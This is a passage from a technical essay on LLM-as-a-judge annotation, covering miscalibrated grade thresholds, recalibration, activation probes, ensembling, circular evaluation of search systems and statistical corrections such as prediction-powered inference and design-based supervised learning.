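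A Rasch model, a standard tool for separating how strict raters are from how good the rated items are, makes the difference precise. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to ratings of summaries. Leaving aside its term for different quality criteria, the log-odds that rater $r$ gives summary $i$ a grade of $c+1$ rather than $c$ are

$$\log \frac{P(y_{ri} = c+1)}{P(y_{ri} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \tau_c$$

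Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the summary, $\rho_r$ is the severity of the rater and $\tau_c$ is the threshold between the two grades. Greater severity raises every threshold by the same amount. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the idea to hate speech, where a severe rater needs a more hateful comment before calling it hateful.

If misplaced thresholds are the problem, the model and people roughly agree on $\theta$ but differ in $\rho$ or $\tau$. If the model has lost information, its $\theta$ barely distinguishes texts that people put in neighbouring grades.

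Recalibration can distinguish misplaced thresholds from missing information. A researcher labels a small sample by hand, then fits a rule that converts the model's scores into human grades. If the rule never gives a lower grade to a higher score, it moves the thresholds without reversing the order of any two texts. It should restore agreement if the thresholds are misplaced. If information is missing, the rule can correct how often the model uses each grade but not which texts get that grade.

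### Ten reviews and two models

In this invented example, a person grades ten reviews from 1 to 5, and two models score them from 0 to 100. Dividing the range into equal fifths turns the scores into grades.

| Review | Human grade | Strict model: score | Strict model: grade | Strict model: recalibrated | Blurred model: score | Blurred model: grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
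| B | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 24 | 2 | 3 | 50 | 3 |
| F | 3 | 33 | 2 | 3 | 50 | 3 |
| G | 4 | 42 | 3 | 4 | 90 | 5 |
| H | 4 | 55 | 3 | 4 | 95 | 5 |
| I | 5 | 67 | 4 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| J | 5 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 5 |

The strict model never scores a review above one that the person graded higher, but it matches the person's grade on only three of the ten reviews, for a kappa of 0.13. The blurred model matches on six, for a kappa of 0.50, so it looks like a much better annotator.

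Recalibration reverses this. The person gave each grade to a fifth of the reviews, so the two reviews with a model's lowest scores get a 1, the next two get a 2, and so on. The strict model now matches the person on all ten reviews. No rule for converting scores to grades can get the blurred model above six, because it gave each of the scores 10, 15, 90 and 95 to two reviews that the person graded differently. For example, it gave a 10 to one review that the person graded 1 and another that the person graded 2. With real data, the researcher would need more than ten labels and would have to test the new thresholds on different texts.

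The blurred model's scores still have a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human grades, compared with 0.98 for the strict model. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't prove that a model can separate neighbouring grades.

If the strict model had reported only its whole-number grades, recalibration would have matched at most eight reviews, because the model gave reviews A to D the same grade. A model can contain information that its answer leaves out, and some of the remedies below extract that information.

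### Moving the thresholds

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 recalibration methods on five datasets with five-point ratings. The models included GPT-5 and Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. The method that did best overall was quantile matching, the same one that repaired the strict model. It converts a model score $j$ to

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

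where $F_J$ is the share of model scores at or below a given value and $F_H$ is the same share for human grades. Median exact agreement rose from about 0.42 to 0.55, and the median error fell from about 0.77 grades to 0.53. The median rank correlation with human grades stayed at 0.494, both for this method and across the others.

The thresholds were wrong, and moving them helped, but the models still disagreed with people on 45% of items. The gain may overstate how well the models distinguish the grades. In the earlier fixed-correlation case, two annotators whose perceptions correlated at 0.8 matched on only 47% of items with five equal groups. The models reached 55% with a much lower correlation, which suggests that the human grades were concentrated in a few values, so a model could raise its exact agreement just by using the common grades more often. Kappa would have shown how much of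 the gain came from this.

Before recalibration, the average error of GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, was about 0.14 grades larger than GPT-5's. Recalibration reduced the gap to 0.02, averaged over all the methods, so most of GPT-5's advantage over GPT-OSS-20b seems to have come from better thresholds. The error of Llama 3.2 1B, which is much smaller, was 0.57 grades larger than GPT-5's before recalibration and still 0.32 larger afterwards, as one would expect if it lacked information that GPT-5 had.

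No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset in which every item has its own scoring instructions. A model may be too strict under one set of instructions and too lenient under another, and a single rule can't correct both.

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found a larger problem with thresholds and a smaller benefit from fixing them. People with relevant work experience rated AI-written responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, and the study compared their ratings with those from 33 combinations of model and prompt. On average, 29 combinations scored the responses lower than the workers did, and the other four scored them higher. Claude Opus 4.7 scored them 3.2 points lower. Recalibration reduced the average bias to 0.003 points or less for the 32 combinations with nearly complete data, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the workers'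 individual ratings.

Despite the study's title, the order was only partly right. When the workers had rated one response to a task above another, the best combination agreed 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program trained on 36,649 worker ratings, which looked only at the words in each response, reached 64%. Each response had only one rating, and another worker might have rated it differently, which may explain some of the shortfall.

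Correct totals after recalibration are weak evidence that a model is good. Lyu and Thompson also recalibrated the models to estimate the share of responses that workers rated 7 or higher. The error fell to 0.1 percentage points or less, but a constant estimate that didn't use the models' scores did about as well.

### How many labels recalibration needs

Moving every threshold by the same amount takes fewer labels than learning a separate position for each one. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) uses a correction with five parameters. The two that matter most here are an offset $d$, which moves all the model's grades up or down, and a stretch $s$, which spreads them out or pulls them together. A grade of $y$ becomes a distribution centred on $sy + d$.

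A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters needed different corrections for different tasks. It gave Amazon reviews too few stars, which calls for an offset. On transcripts of people giving opinions in videos, its seven-level sentiment grades were too extreme and needed pulling towards neutral. Recalibrating a model on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

With between 5 and 100 human labels, the method had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 tests. Log loss penalises confident wrong answers heavily, so it reflects the model's confidence as well as the position of the thresholds. With 20 labels, the 7B model's log loss fell from 1.34 to 0.47 on music reviews and from 5.81 to 1.33 on video transcripts. Making the model less confident, without changing its most likely grade, lowered the loss to 0.69 and 1.68 respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting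 overconfidence.

More flexible methods need more labels. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple linear correction worked better with 100 labels, while a method that can reshape the whole distribution of scores worked better with 1,500. Subasic and colleagues found that methods that learn from one label or batch at a time were typically about 9% short of their best result after 100 labels and 5–6% short after 200.

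### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Recalibrating a model's grades can't recover a distinction that the model represents internally but that its grades don't reflect. To look for such distinctions, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the human grade from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the two explanations. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B graded 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers used the median grade of three experts as the reference, fitted each correction on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for fluency.

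| Source of the grade | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own grade | −0.419 | −0.106 |
| Model's score with thresholds moved | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Correction using the probabilities of all five grades | 0.380 | 0.392 |
| Probe on activations | 0.558 | 0.600 |

Giving every summary the same grade would score about zero, so raising alpha from negative to zero requires no information from the model. Moving the thresholds recovers about half of the probe's score above zero, and using all five probabilities recovers about two-thirds. The remaining third comes from information in the model's activations that is missing from its answer probabilities. Individual experts averaged 0.571 against the median of the other two, so the probes did about as well as a person, although they were scored against the median of all three experts, which is a slightly easier target.

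The models may also have been judging something different from what the experts judged. The fluency prompt told the models to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. Crowd workers had a negative alpha on fluency too, at −0.39.

On the other three criteria, moving the thresholds lowered alpha in five of six comparisons. This drop may reflect lost information, but the method may also contribute to it, because it predicts an average grade for each score and averages tend to fall away from the ends of the scale. The probes still achieved higher alpha than the models' own grades in five of those six comparisons. For coherence, they raised alpha from 0.500 to 0.681 for Gemma and from 0.590 to 0.683 for Qwen.

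The training and test sets could both contain summaries of the same article or from the same summarising system, so the probes might have learned to recognise weak systems. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) avoided this kind of overlap by testing their probes only on new search queries. Six small models graded TREC 2020 passages from 0 to 3 with the UMBRELA prompt. Human assessors gave the top grade to 5.7% of the passages.

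| Model | Passages given a 3 | Quadratic kappa, model's grade | Quadratic kappa, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.0% | 0.239 | 0.393 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.5% | 0.242 | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.9% | 0.255 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.7% | 0.419 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 0.439 | 0.427 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.1% | 0.430 | 0.395 |

The probes clearly helped the first three models, which gave far too many high grades, but made little difference to the Qwen models. A probe learns well-placed thresholds from human labels. Bernardelle and colleagues didn't recalibrate the models' own grades, so their results can't show whether the probes found hidden information or only corrected the thresholds. Even with probes, Gemma and Llama remained behind all three Qwen models, so thresholds don't explain the whole gap.

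### Bunched scores and token probabilities

Models often give most texts one of the same few scores. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues call this heaping in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025). They had five open models score fear in survey answers about immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings, each from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Moving the thresholds can't separate two advertisements that both got an 8.

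The probabilities behind the answer sometimes can. A researcher can average the possible numbers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)}$$

Weighting each possible score by its probability gives 6.4 for a text with a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7, and 5.9 for one with a 90% chance of a 6 and a 10% chance of a 5. Taking only the most likely score would give both texts a 6. Licht and colleagues found that averaging generally brought scores closer to human judgements, so the probabilities contained information that was missing from the single score.

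Averaging hardly helped Llama 3.3 70B, which was so confident that its averages stayed close to its original answers. With no examples in the prompt, Llama ordered the advertisements about as well as Qwen 2.5 72B (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91, respectively), but its typical error was more than twice as large (0.29 versus 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1). *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) likewise found that probes worked better than probabilities when the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

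Averaging is also hard with closed models. When Licht and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o, the interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which for over 90% of texts left out at least one of the nine numbers.

### Pairwise comparison and fine-tuning

Pairwise prompts avoid the problem of thresholds. Licht and colleagues turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score $z$ such that text $i$ beats text $j$ with probability $e^{z_i}/(e^{z_i} + e^{z_j})$. They computed the human reference scores the same way from people's comparisons.

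The study also tested fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples. DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model, learned from the human comparisons to score one text at a time. The table gives rank correlations with the reference scores, with the typical error in brackets. The prompted model is Qwen 2.5 72B.

| Method | Immigration fear | Negative advertisements | Grandstanding |
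| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged scores, no examples | 0.81 (0.23) | 0.91 (0.13) | 0.60 (0.21) |
| Averaged scores, five examples | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.92 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.29) |
| Pairwise, five examples | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) |
| Fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.73 (0.22) |
| Fine-tuned on all training pairs | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.19) | 0.78 (0.16) |

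With five examples, pairwise prompts ordered the texts less well than averaged scores did on all three tasks. This seems to contradict Arabzadeh and Clarke, whose pairwise prompts reproduced the human order of search passages better than grades did. The results probably differ because their grades were whole numbers from 0 to 3, which often tie, while averaged scores rarely do. Much of the advantage of comparisons over grades may come from breaking ties.

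Pairwise prompts had smaller errors than averaged scores with five examples on two of the three tasks. This could mean that they space texts more accurately, but the test somewhat favours them because the reference scores also came from pairwise comparisons.

Fine-tuning helped most on grandstanding, where it raised the rank correlation from 0.66 for the best prompt to 0.78. Shifting thresholds can't change the order of texts, so the smaller model must have learned something about grandstanding that the prompted models weren't using. Fine-tuning added nothing for the advertisements, where prompting already reached 0.92. Qwen's scores for the advertisements also agreed with the human comparisons slightly better than experts' direct ratings did (0.85). These prompted models are now old, so newer ones may need fine-tuning less often.

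The benefit also depends on the training method and data. Rahmani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.182 on four-grade relevance for a Llama 3 8B model trained on earlier labels for the same challenge. A version also trained on three years of TREC labels did worse, at 0.147. Another team's fine-tuned version of the same model reached 0.282.

### Definitions, examples and reasoning

Better instructions can help with either problem because they can explain what a label means and where one grade ends and the next begins, but the gains are often small. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared many prompt versions by their average agreement with three human coders, on a scale of 0 to 1. Explicit classification rules raised agreement by about 0.031, standard wording for the labels by 0.016, and a sentence giving the model a role by 0.013.

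Examples helped more in Licht and colleagues' tests, particularly with small models. Five random examples raised Qwen 2.5 7B's rank correlation on immigration fear from 0.63 to 0.81. Examples chosen to illustrate particular points on the scale weren't consistently better than random ones, which suggests that the model was learning what counts as fear rather than where to put the thresholds.

Examples can even make the thresholds worse. On grandstanding, they raised Llama 3.1 8B's rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.61 but increased its error from 0.16 to 0.39, so looking only at the correlation would have hidden the problem.

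A researcher with 20 to 100 human labels can put them in the prompt as examples or use them for recalibration. Wang and colleagues tried both with the 7B Qwen model. Compared with recalibration, putting examples in the prompt gave accuracy between six percentage points lower and two points higher, but its log loss was two to three times as high. A researcher could also divide the labels between the two uses.

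There is less evidence that asking a model for reasons helps. In Rahmani and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.252 when it explained its relevance grades, compared with 0.286 for the UMBRELA run on the same data. Fernandes and colleagues' models graded legal documents too generously whether or not they gave a reason first. Asking for reasons may do more for models trained to reason at length, but neither study tested those models separately.

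### Splitting the question into yes-or-no decisions

A researcher can ask a model about 24 emotion labels in a single answer or ask about each label separately. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues compared the two methods on Polish texts in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025). Without fine-tuning, separate questions raised the macro F1 of Gemma 3 1B from 0.250 to 0.363. After fine-tuning on all 24 labels, the difference nearly disappeared (0.722 for separate questions and 0.712 for a single answer). For PLLuM-8B, a Polish model, the single answer was slightly better (0.812 compared with 0.801).

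The early gain came partly because small models have trouble producing a long answer in the required format. Separate questions remove that difficulty without making the emotions easier to tell apart. The reference labels also came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, and people checked only 200 of the 10,000 texts. The experiment therefore shows that splitting the question brought a small model's labels closer to a large model's, but not necessarily closer to people's.

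In the relevance results, which do use human labels, Llama 3 8B reached a kappa of 0.047 with a prompt based on Thomas and colleagues' work and 0.174 when it rated four aspects of relevance before choosing a grade. Kappa rose to 0.237 when it first decided whether a passage was relevant and then graded only the relevant ones. GPT-4o scored 0.239 with this two-step prompt and did better with UMBRELA. Splitting the question seems to help weak models with a complicated task, but these results give no reason to expect it to help a strong model much.

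### Combining several models

Averaging works well against random errors and not at all against shared ones. If each of $k$ models has the same bias $b$ and an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

More models shrink only the second term. If they are all too strict, their average will be just as strict.

Lyu and Thompson's results fit this well. Combinations of several models had a median accuracy of 64% on pairs of responses but scored them 1.3 points too low. Self-consistency, which means asking one model repeatedly and combining its answers, had nearly the same accuracy and scored them 1.5 points too low. Single answers from prompts with examples had a median accuracy of 63% and were 1.6 points too low. The groups used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, but there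 is no sign that averaging corrects a model's thresholds, such as where a 7 begins, even if it makes the model's scores more consistent.

Rahmani and colleagues combined grades from Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with a different prompt. The best of five ways to combine them slightly improved agreement with human assessors, with a kappa of 0.262 compared with 0.245 for the best single model. A similar way of combining them gave a grade of 2 to 1,433 passages, while the human assessors gave it to 808.

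Recalibrating each model before combining them deals with both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues did this with four models, and the combination had a lower log loss than the 7B Qwen model alone in all 28 tests. But with 10 to 20 labels on the video transcripts, the Llama model alone did better than the combination.

Agreement between recalibrated models can be misleading. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 scores from expert panels to recalibrate a group of models that graded diagnoses. The models' average difference from the experts fell to zero, and the models agreed with one another much more. Both changes are largely to be expected when every model's scores are converted to the same expert scale, so they don't show that the models graded individual diagnoses more accurately.

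### Explanations from training

Explanations for models' favourite numbers and misplaced thresholds are mostly conjecture. Licht and colleagues suggest that bunching comes from the training data, where round numbers are more common. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". They also mention that training does little to encourage varied answers. No experiment here tests either idea, and a preference for round numbers wouldn't explain why Llama chose 8 so often on a scale of 1 to 9.

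Preference tuning, which trains a model to give answers people like, is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training after the initial stage makes a model's confidence less accurate. That could explain why averaging over probabilities sometimes fails, but it doesn't show that preference tuning moves thresholds. A good test would give one model the same texts before and after preference tuning, but none of these studies did that.

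Training can't fully explain misplaced thresholds. One of Lyu and Thompson's fine-tuned models scored responses an average of 1.21 points above the workers when given one response at a time, and 0.65 points below them when given several together with some examples. The model was the same, so the change in prompt alone moved its average by almost two points on a nine-point scale. A researcher who changes the prompt after recalibrating should recalibrate again.

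## What label errors do to the results drawn from them

Researchers usually collect labels to calculate something else, such as an average, a count, a ranking or a difference between groups. A labelling error matters only if it changes that result, so the same labels can be good enough for one calculation and useless for another.

### Averages, shares and comparisons

The model in the five-grade worked matrix gets polarity mostly right but exaggerates slight sentiment. With the grades numbered from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive), its labels give these results:

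| Result | Human | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average grade | 0 | −0.01 |
| Variance | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Fully negative | 20% | 37% |
| Slightly negative | 20% | 9% |
| Neutral | 20% | 9% |
| Negative at all | 40% | 46% |

A researcher tracking average sentiment could use these labels as they are. But a researcher counting fully negative texts would get nearly twice the right number, and one studying polarization would find opinions much more spread out than they are. Merging the two negative grades removes most, but not all, of the error in the negative share.

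The average is right partly because this set happens to have as many positive texts as negative ones, so the model's exaggerations in the two directions offset each other. On texts that the human called slightly negative (−1), the model's average is −1.55. In a collection of mild complaints, half slightly negative and half neutral, the human average would be −0.50 and the model's would be −0.80.

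Comparisons between groups can go wrong even when the model treats both groups alike. Suppose a researcher uses this model to compare two newspapers. In paper A, 30% of articles are fully negative, 10% are slightly negative and the rest are positive. In paper B, 20% are fully negative, 50% are slightly negative and the rest are positive. If the model makes the same errors on each grade as in the worked matrix, the results are:

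| Share of articles | Paper A, human | Paper B, human | Paper A, model | Paper B, model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully negative | 30% | 20% | 35% | 52% |
| Negative at all | 40% | 70% | 39% | 65% |

The model's labels reverse the first comparison but give roughly the right result for the second. Paper B has many slightly negative articles, and the model labels 65% of such articles fully negative.

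A little algebra shows when a reversal is possible. Let $\pi$ be the true share of texts with some label, $r$ the model's recall for it, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of other texts that wrongly get the label. The model's share is then $r\pi + f(1-\pi)$. If $r$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the difference that the model finds is

$$(r - f)(\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

Errors of this kind shrink a difference but can't reverse it, as long as recall exceeds the false-alarm rate. In the newspaper example, the false-alarm rate for "fully negative" is 9% in paper A and 41% in paper B, because paper B has more borderline articles. Fine labels are especially prone to uneven rates like these because they create more borders between categories.

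*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a study's estimates in any direction if the model's errors are related to the variables under study. With two groups of equal size, errors on 5% of all texts can change the difference between the groups by at most ten percentage points. A change that large is enough to create or reverse many of the differences that social scientists report.

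### Rankings of search systems

Label errors affect rankings much less. TREC uses relevance labels to score search systems, then ranks the systems by their scores. Rahmani and colleagues checked whether scoring the TREC 2023 systems with each of the 42 sets of model labels in the LLMJudge collection put them in the same order as scoring them with the human labels. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

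Tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, although four-grade kappa was only 0.06 to 0.29. About 2% of pairs swap places at a tau of 0.95, and about 9% do at 0.83. The table shows five of the runs. The average grades come from the published label counts. The human average was 0.90.

| Run | Four-grade kappa | Tau | Average grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prophet-setting2 (Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned) | 0.176 | 0.952 | 0.50 |
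| TREMA-4prompts (Llama 3 8B) | 0.183 | 0.948 | 1.46 |
| willia-umbrela1 (GPT-4o) | 0.286 | 0.901 | 0.72 |
| TREMA-nuggets (GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5) | 0.060 | 0.866 | 0.92 |
| TREMA-rubric0 (GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5) | 0.078 | 0.828 | 0.33 |

The two runs with the highest tau have very different thresholds. One gave an average grade about half the human average, and the other gave an average more than 50% above it. Neither shift did much harm to the ranking of systems, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient affects all the systems in roughly the same way. Errors that are less systematic partly cancel out, because each system's score is an average over many passages and 25 queries.

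A run's agreement with the human labels barely predicted how well it ranked the systems. The six runs with the highest kappas had an average tau of 0.90, the same as the average for all 42 runs. An accurate average grade also didn't guarantee accurate individual labels. TREMA-nuggets came closest of these five to the human average, but its labels were hardly better than chance.

The result also depends on how the researcher scores the systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier tests on Brazilian Portuguese collections in which model and human labels gave similar rankings on NDCG, which uses the graded labels, and on a measure of how high the first relevant result appears, but not on precision and recall in the top ten results. A misplaced threshold between relevant and irrelevant could explain at most part of this difference, because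 the first-result measure needs that threshold just as precision and recall do.

### Close contests and circular evaluation

High correlations had appeared before LLMJudge. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to relabel passages from TREC 2021 and got a tau of 0.86, but still advised against dropping human assessors. After TREC 2024, however, Upadhyay and colleagues found that UMBRELA's labels had a tau of 0.89 with human labels across 75 systems, and argued that it could replace fully manual judgements.

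Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagree. They first object that a few very weak systems make a high tau easy to reach, because any judge can tell them from good ones. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so about a quarter of pairs swapped places. This matters because researchers who claim a better search system are usually competing with the top systems.

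Some of this drop would occur with any judge. The best systems have similar scores, and the comparison used only 27 queries, so chance could easily reorder them. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge the noise, but they don't report how well two sets of human assessors would agree on the top 20. Without that baseline, a tau of 0.51 shows that the automatic ranking is unreliable at the top, but not that a second human ranking would match the first more closely.

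Their second objection is stronger. Clarke's team entered a system designed to exploit automatic judging. It collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then used GPT-4o comparisons to order the best ones. The system ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

UMBRELA's rankings can become unreliable even without deliberate cheating, because using a language model to reorder search results is a legitimate way to improve a search system. To see what would happen if everyone did it, Clarke and Dietz reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades. The results generally got better according to the human labels. But when Clarke and Dietz also used UMBRELA to score the reordered results, its tau with the human ranking fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, from about 0.84 before. Among the top five it was −0.40, so seven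 of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems had nearly perfect scores of over 0.95 from UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 from people.

This simulation is a worst case because the systems and the judge used the same labels. A system built on a different model would share only some of the judge's errors. Still, the problem will get worse as more search systems use language models, and high correlations on older systems provide little information about it.

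*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) proposes dividing the labelling between models and people. Its method recalibrates a model's relevance scores on a few human grades, estimates the uncertainty of each one, and sends the uncertain cases to people. This could save a lot of human work, but it doesn't solve circularity, because if a search system and its judge make the same confident mistake, no person will see it. A safer arrangement is to use model labels to rule out weak systems and human labels to compare the best ones.

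### Published studies redone with model labels

Social scientists more often use labels to test whether two groups differ. Baumann and colleagues tested how often model labels would lead to the wrong answer. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and wrote 2,361 hypotheses. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and then repeatedly with labels from 18 models, using several prompts for each task.

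Of the tests that found no significant difference with human labels, 26% found one with GPT-4o's labels. Of the differences that were significant with human labels, 32% lost significance and 4% became significant in the opposite direction. When hypotheses with and without a real difference were weighted equally, GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time. The rate was 50% for Llama 3.2 1B, hardly better than the 53% for labels chosen at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was off by an average of 41%.

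The 31% figure somewhat exaggerates the harm. A result with a p-value of 0.04 in the human labels and 0.06 in the model labels counts as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence has barely changed. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. Labels from a second team of human coders would presumably change some conclusions too. On the other hand, the researchers dropped texts that human labellers disagreed on, so the models labelled easier texts than they would in practice.

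Coarse labels can also lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues turned every task into yes-or-no comparisons of one class against the rest. For at least some models, the risk of a wrong conclusion exceeded 65% both on a task that originally sorted manifesto text into 46 detailed issues and on one that sorted tweets into two ideologies. On a two-class task about essays, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Higher F1 generally reduced the risk but only weakly predicted whether a particular conclusion would be right.

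Baumann and colleagues showed that a researcher who wanted a particular result could often get it by choosing among models and prompts. They could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and reverse 68% of the significant differences. They call this "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

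In *Data Annotation with Large Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 15 models to relabel the data of 14 published political science studies. Agreement between the models and the original labels was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 to 0.41. The new labels changed the studies' conclusions 37% of the time. A conclusion counted as changed if an estimate differed in sign or statistical significance, according to *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a reader's notes on the study. With the same prompt and texts, one model's labels sometimes gave a strongly negative estimate and another's a strongly positive one.

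A changed conclusion may still be correct, because some of the original labels came from older machine-learning classifiers, which also make errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* questions whether human labels should have priority at all. Three PhD students and 13 models applied the same codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, all with yes-or-no labels. On the seven tasks where the students agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and those same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

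The models also had trouble with the same texts as the students. On the more reliable tasks, models matched one student's label on 89% of texts where the other two students agreed, and on 66% of texts where those two disagreed. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from unclear texts or codebooks. Rewriting one codebook raised the students' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved.

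A model can agree with people as often as they agree with one another and still bias a comparison between groups. If people's disagreements on unclear texts go in both directions, they roughly cancel out. But if a model always resolves unclear texts in the same direction, and one group has more of them, the comparison will be biased.

In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) had recent models label tweets by US legislators as civil or uncivil, then estimated the difference between the parties. Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats in the human labels, but more uncivil in the labels from all ten combinations of model and prompt. Eight of those ten differences were statistically significant.

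Agreement between the models would have given false reassurance here. For the average pair among the five best combinations, both were wrong on 52% of the tweets that at least one got wrong, compared with 13% if their errors had been independent. All five were wrong on 10% of the tweets.

RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human-labelled tweets, made different mistakes and came close to the human estimate. The larger models did better on attack advertisements in election campaigns, where the best ones gave nearly the same estimate as human labels. A researcher without human labels couldn't have known whether a model's estimate was close to the human one.

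### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

A fairly small set of human labels can remove the bias from an estimate if the researcher chooses the texts at random. In the basic method, the researcher calculates the result from the model's labels, measures the model's average error on the random sample, and subtracts that error from the result.

Suppose a researcher has 100,000 texts and wants to know how many are fully negative. The model is the one from the worked matrix.

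1. The model labels all the texts and calls 37,000 of them, or 37%, fully negative.
2. The researcher draws 400 texts at random, and a person labels them without seeing the model's answers.
3. The researcher compares the two sets of labels. If the sample has the same error rates as the worked matrix, the model wrongly called 72 texts fully negative and missed 4 that were.
4. The model therefore overstated the share by (72 − 4) / 400, or 17 percentage points.
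5. Subtracting 17 from 37 gives 20%, which is the right answer.

With $N$ texts in total and $n$ in the random sample, where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's label and $Y$ the human one, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}}\left(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i\right)$$

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) applies the same idea to each text, which makes it easier to use in a regression. It replaces the label of text $i$ with

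$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{S_i}{p_i}\left(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probability that the text would be in the sample. In the example, $p_i$ is 0.004, so each sampled text represents 250 texts. A sampled text that the model wrongly called negative gets a value of 1 − 250 = −249, and a negative one that it missed gets 250. These values look absurd individually, but the total over all texts is 37,000 − 72 × 250 + 4 × 250 = 20,000, or 20% again. The researcher then uses these values in place of the labels, for example to estimate the difference between two newspapers.

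DSL can also combine several models' labels into a better prediction before correcting it. The researcher must fit that combination on some of the human-labeled texts and apply it to others, so that no text's own human label influences its prediction. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that DSL often removed more bias than prediction-powered inference, but that its performance varied more between datasets.

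The correction removes bias whatever the model's accuracy, but accuracy determines how precise the result is. The uncertainty comes from $Y - \hat{Y}$, the model's errors, rather than from $Y$, the labels themselves. Model labels therefore help only if the errors vary less than the labels do. With the same 400 human labels, the worked matrix gives these 95% margins of error:

| Result | Corrected model labels | Human labels alone |
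| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully negative | ±4 points | ±4 points |
| Negative at all | ±3 points | ±5 points |
| Average grade | ±0.09 | ±0.14 |

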